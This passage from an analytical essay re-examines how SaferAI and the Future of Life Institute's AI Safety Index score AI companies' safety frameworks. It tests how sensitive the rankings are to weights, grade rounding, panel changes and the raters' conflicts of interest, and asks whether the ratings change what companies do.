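| How weights are set | Researchers fix them in advance | No weights | Each reviewer decides within a domain, and domains count equally | The author decides, by importance and available evidence |
| What readers can see | Marks, weights and explanations | The method and sample grades only | Average grades, the evidence and selected comments | Marks, weights and details for each category |
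| Most recent version | Ratings updated in July 2026 | 2024 | July 2026 | September 2025 |

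## How far do the scores depend on the rater's choices?

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in SaferAI's ranking under a range of weights, but their order depends on the weights. The letter grades in the AI Safety Index are less stable. Three companies failed in July 2026, but only one would have failed if the Future of Life Institute had rounded scores to the nearest grade.

The figures below are our recalculations, which apply different weights and rounding rules to the raters' published scores. Because those scores are already rounded, differences of less than a point mean little.

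### Changing SaferAI's weights

Stelling and colleagues don't explain why SaferAI's four dimensions should each count for a quarter of the total. A rater might give governance less weight because large companies may have left their existing governance out of their frameworks, or more weight because a safeguard is not much use if nobody has the authority to insist on it.

The table shows what happens when one dimension's weight falls from 25% to 10% and the other three rise to 30% each.

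| Company | Equal weights | Less governance | Less identification | Less analysis | Less treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3 | 31.3 | 35.9 | 36.9 | 32.9 |
| OpenAI | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.5 | 34.3 | 32.3 |
| G42 | 24.3 | 21.5 | 25.7 | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| Meta | 21.3 | 22.5 | 20.9 | 20.1 | 21.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.5 | 22.2 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.2 |
| Microsoft | 18.3 | 16.9 | 20.5 | 19.3 | 16.3 |
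| Amazon | 17.8 | 17.1 | 19.1 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| xAI | 16.0 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 18.2 |

With less weight on governance, OpenAI passes Anthropic and G42 falls from third to fifth. OpenAI takes first place once governance counts for less than about 19% of the total score, and G42 keeps third place until governance counts for less than about 14%.

However, no set of weights for the four dimensions could put a third company first. OpenAI outscores nine of the other ten companies in every dimension. The exception is G42, which beats OpenAI on governance, but Anthropic outscores G42 in every dimension. The gap between the top two and everyone else is also at least seven points in every column. The scores therefore support the claim that these two companies had the most complete frameworks by SaferAI's criteria, but not that Anthropic's was better than OpenAI's.

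Weights within a dimension matter too. If Anthropic lost its half marks for the pause clause, which counts for 3.25% of SaferAI's total, its score would fall by only 1.6 points, but that would put it behind OpenAI.

A rater who thought readiness to stop was a framework's main purpose might give the clause a fifth of the total weight and shrink the other weights in proportion. Anthropic would then lose 10 points by dropping its promise and score about 27%, almost level with Meta's 2025 framework at 26%. OpenAI would score 36%. Neither calculation credits Anthropic for what it added in version 3, such as Risk Reports, so they show how much the weight matters and don't estimate its current score.

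### Where the grade boundaries fall

OpenAI's overall grade in the AI Safety Index fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026. Its score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C. The July scorecard shows a downward arrow for OpenAI and none for Google DeepMind.

One reviewer's grade could have raised OpenAI's overall score by roughly the amount it needed. The December edition required grades from at least three reviewers in each domain. If three people graded a domain in July and one of them had given OpenAI a B- instead of a C+, its overall score would have risen by about 0.02.

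OpenAI's total barely changed, but its grades in five areas changed more. It fell from B to C+ in Risk Assessment, from C+ to C in Governance and from B to B- in Information Sharing. It rose from C- to C in Current Harms and from D to D+ in Existential Safety. These changes are more informative than the change in the overall grade, though the institute had added two indicators to Current Harms.

The institute also rounds down, so a company gets a grade only if its score reaches that grade's full value. The next table compares this with rounding to the nearest grade. The last column shows grades rounded down on a scale without pluses or minuses, the method the Future of Life Institute describes on the index's web page.

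| Company | July 2026 score | Published grade | Nearest grade | Whole letters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

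The number of failing companies is one, three or five, depending on the rule. The institute highlighted the three published failures, one each from the United States, China and Europe, as evidence that poor safety is a global problem. The low scores support that conclusion under any of the rules, but the pattern of one failure per region depends on rounding down. The order of the companies is the same under every rule, and the scores are the better basis for comparing them.

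### Why Anthropic's framework grade rose

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, although the company had dropped its unilateral promise to pause in the meantime. Its December score was 2.65, and a B- requires at least 2.7. The July edition does not give domain scores, so the rise could be as small as 0.05.

In July, the reviewers had more to read, including version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, with its Risk Reports and outside reviews. They also saw Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company had not published when the December panel did its grading. The compliance framework defines large-scale harm in numbers and covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the policy's thresholds do not cover. A reviewer could reasonably have decided that these additions outweighed the lost promise.

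The panel also changed. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left, and Robert Trager joined. If one of the departing reviewers had scored frameworks strictly, the average could have risen without any of the remaining reviewers changing their minds.

Other companies' scores suggest how much the panel's grading can shift. Both panels graded xAI's framework of August 2025. It scored 1.50 in December but got a D in July, which means a score below 1.3. Alibaba Cloud had no framework either time, but its score rose from 0.55 to at least 0.7. Scores thus moved by at least 0.15 to 0.2 without any change in the companies' documents, three or four times the smallest rise that would explain Anthropic's new grade. The reviewers may have considered other evidence, such as Alibaba Cloud's safety team, or raised their expectations of xAI. Even so, Anthropic's B- is weak evidence that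 the panel preferred the new policy to the old one.

The institute could settle this by asking the same reviewers to grade both versions of Anthropic's policy, and by publishing their individual grades without names.

### Where the raters disagree

The December edition can be compared fairly directly with SaferAI's study because the panel graded frameworks from the same period. The table also includes the panel's Risk Assessment scores, which concern the tests companies actually ran.

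| Company | SaferAI's study | Index, framework | Index, testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.65 | 3.18 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.55 | 3.00 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.45 | 2.68 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.62 | 1.18 |
| xAI | 16% | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| Z.ai | Not scored | 0.88 | 1.50 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Among the five companies that both raters scored, the two framework rankings put nine of the ten pairs in the same order and differ only on Meta and Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch also disagrees with SaferAI about this pair. It gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to the scores that Stelling and colleagues cite.

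Much of the difference between SaferAI's scores and AI Lab Watch's comes from SaferAI's decision to score only written commitments. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 21 points, about 16 of them for risk assessment and safety research.

Meta gained marks under SaferAI's method for setting out specific threat scenarios and a process for adding new risks after release. Google DeepMind lost marks for discretionary language. Meta led Google DeepMind by less than a point overall. It was six points ahead on risk analysis and seven behind on risk treatment, so a small change in the weights would reverse their order.

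But the difference between text and conduct doesn't explain the Index's framework scores, because those also concern published policies. The panel and SaferAI read much the same documents but valued different things. The panel put Google DeepMind only 0.10 behind OpenAI and 0.83 ahead of Meta, while SaferAI put it 13 points behind OpenAI and level with Meta. The panel liked Google DeepMind's coverage of manipulation and misalignment and its early-warning tests, and it criticised Meta for covering few risks and not making clear how it would halt development.

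Neither rater has published a measure of how often its own scorers agree. In the study of the White House commitments, two people scoring separately agreed on about three quarters of yes-or-no questions. Agreement on SaferAI's seven-point scale would probably be lower, since scorers have more ways to differ. SaferAI could measure this by having two people separately assign a sample of its 780 marks before discussing them.

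### Shared evidence and conflicts of interest

The Future of Life Institute relies on SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its framework grades, so the two raters are less independent than their separate publications suggest. If SaferAI overlooked a passage or left a topic out of its criteria, the Index's reviewers might well miss it too. Agreement on nine pairs out of ten is therefore less impressive. But the reviewers don't just copy SaferAI's conclusions, as their disagreement over Google DeepMind shows.

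SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which it then ranked third. This could have helped G42 without any deliberate favouritism, because people who know a checklist's criteria tend to write documents that meet them. G42 scored 90% for having a risk committee, for external audits and for encouraging staff to report problems. These criteria are part of the governance score, on which G42's third place depends heavily.

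The connection also affects the peer ceiling, because G42 scored highest on some criteria, including having a risk committee, for which no other company got more than 25%. The claim that companies could reach 54% by copying their peers therefore depends partly on a document that SaferAI helped to write. SaferAI could publish the ceiling with and without G42.

The Future of Life Institute has a different kind of conflict of interest, because it campaigns on AI policy and grades companies partly on whether they cooperate with it. Two of the ten indicators for Information Sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute issued. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall score and could move it by up to 0.14, nearly five times the drop that lost OpenAI its C+.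 The institute could remove the problem by reporting both facts without grading them.

Axios points out that several members of the panel share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. These concerns would be more likely to lower every company's grade than to change the ranking, since a reviewer who thinks no company has a credible plan will mark them all down. They could still favour companies whose leaders talk about extreme risks, because the Index includes an indicator for that. The institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

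Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises developers that publish their models' weights, because their customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to add. The objection has some merit. One indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining a model, and preventing this is very hard once the weights are public. But a company that publishes weights can still publish a framework, as Mistral promised to do at Seoul, and Z.ai, which also releases weights, scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

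### Does good drafting earn more than good conduct?

Under SaferAI's method, a company can raise its score by rewriting its framework without changing what it does. Stating a risk tolerance as a probability and a severity counts for 2.3% of the total score, and no company scored above 10% on it. If one carefully written paragraph raised a company's mark on this criterion from 0% to 75%, its total would rise by 1.7 points, slightly more than Anthropic would lose by giving up its promise to pause.

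Such a paragraph would have some value, because critics could ask whether the company's decisions were consistent with it. But a company could write it in an afternoon, while a real commitment to pause might force it to give up a product. SaferAI weights practices by how important they are for managing risk, not by how hard they are to keep, so an easy promise can score as well as a difficult one.

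Stelling and colleagues reply that their criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly. A company might avoid detailed commitments because they could expose it to legal liability, but they see that exposure as part of the accountability a framework is meant to provide. This is a good answer to a company that complains its unpublished practices earn no credit, but it doesn't help much with a company that publishes promises and ignores them. Stelling and colleagues accept that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputations.

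Companies with better frameworks seem to test their models better. Across the eight companies in the December Index, the correlation between the framework and testing scores is about 0.9, and the top three companies are in the same order on both. Eight companies are a small sample, though, and some of the same reviewers may have graded both domains, so a good impression of a company's policy could have raised its testing grade. One exception is Z.ai, which had no framework but scored higher on testing than Meta and xAI, which both had one. It scored higher because it let outside evaluators publish their results uncensored and had them test models before wide internal use.

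Scoring companies on their published documents may also be unfair to those in countries where regulators expect something else. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese companies may publish few voluntary commitments partly because they deal with regulators through other channels. Since December, it has given reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to reduce this bias. Reviewers then have to decide whether a company deserves credit for doing what the law requires. In July, the institute said the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership".

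Judging companies' conduct instead of their text would not fully solve the problem, because outsiders see little of that conduct. The institute does not grade companies on how much they invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this. SaferAI grades security, but only on what a company writes about it.

### Do rankings change what companies do?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them now take part, after little interest at first. But the number that answered stayed at five between December and July, with Meta replacing xAI, and the share fell from 63% to 56% because the Index had added Mistral. Taking part also counts towards a company's grade, so a company may answer only to improve its grade.

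Comparing the two editions' recommendations gives mixed results. In December, the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to complete the survey, and Meta did. Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblowing policy, and by July it had done so. Nearly half of the survey is about whistleblowing, so the Index may have encouraged this, but California's new protections for whistleblowers took effect in January and could also explain it.

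Companies have been slower to follow advice that would limit their choices. The institute asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for more measurable thresholds in December and asked all three again in July. It also repeated its request that Google DeepMind clarify who makes decisions. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction on pausing, and in July the institute asked it to reverse the change.

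Stelling and colleagues write that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They cite four works, which are weak evidence for this claim. Judging by their titles, three are about corporate reputation and recruitment or the public shaming of corporate offenders, and none is about AI companies. The fourth, evidently cited by mistake, is a 1997 study of contraceptive knowledge among adolescents in Nigeria.

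The raters could collect better evidence of whether their ratings influence companies. SaferAI wrote specific suggestions for every company on every criterion, so it could check whether companies adopted them more often than comparable improvements nobody had publicly recommended. If they did, that would suggest the ratings had some influence. SaferAI would also need to check whether the companies had changed their practices or only their wording.
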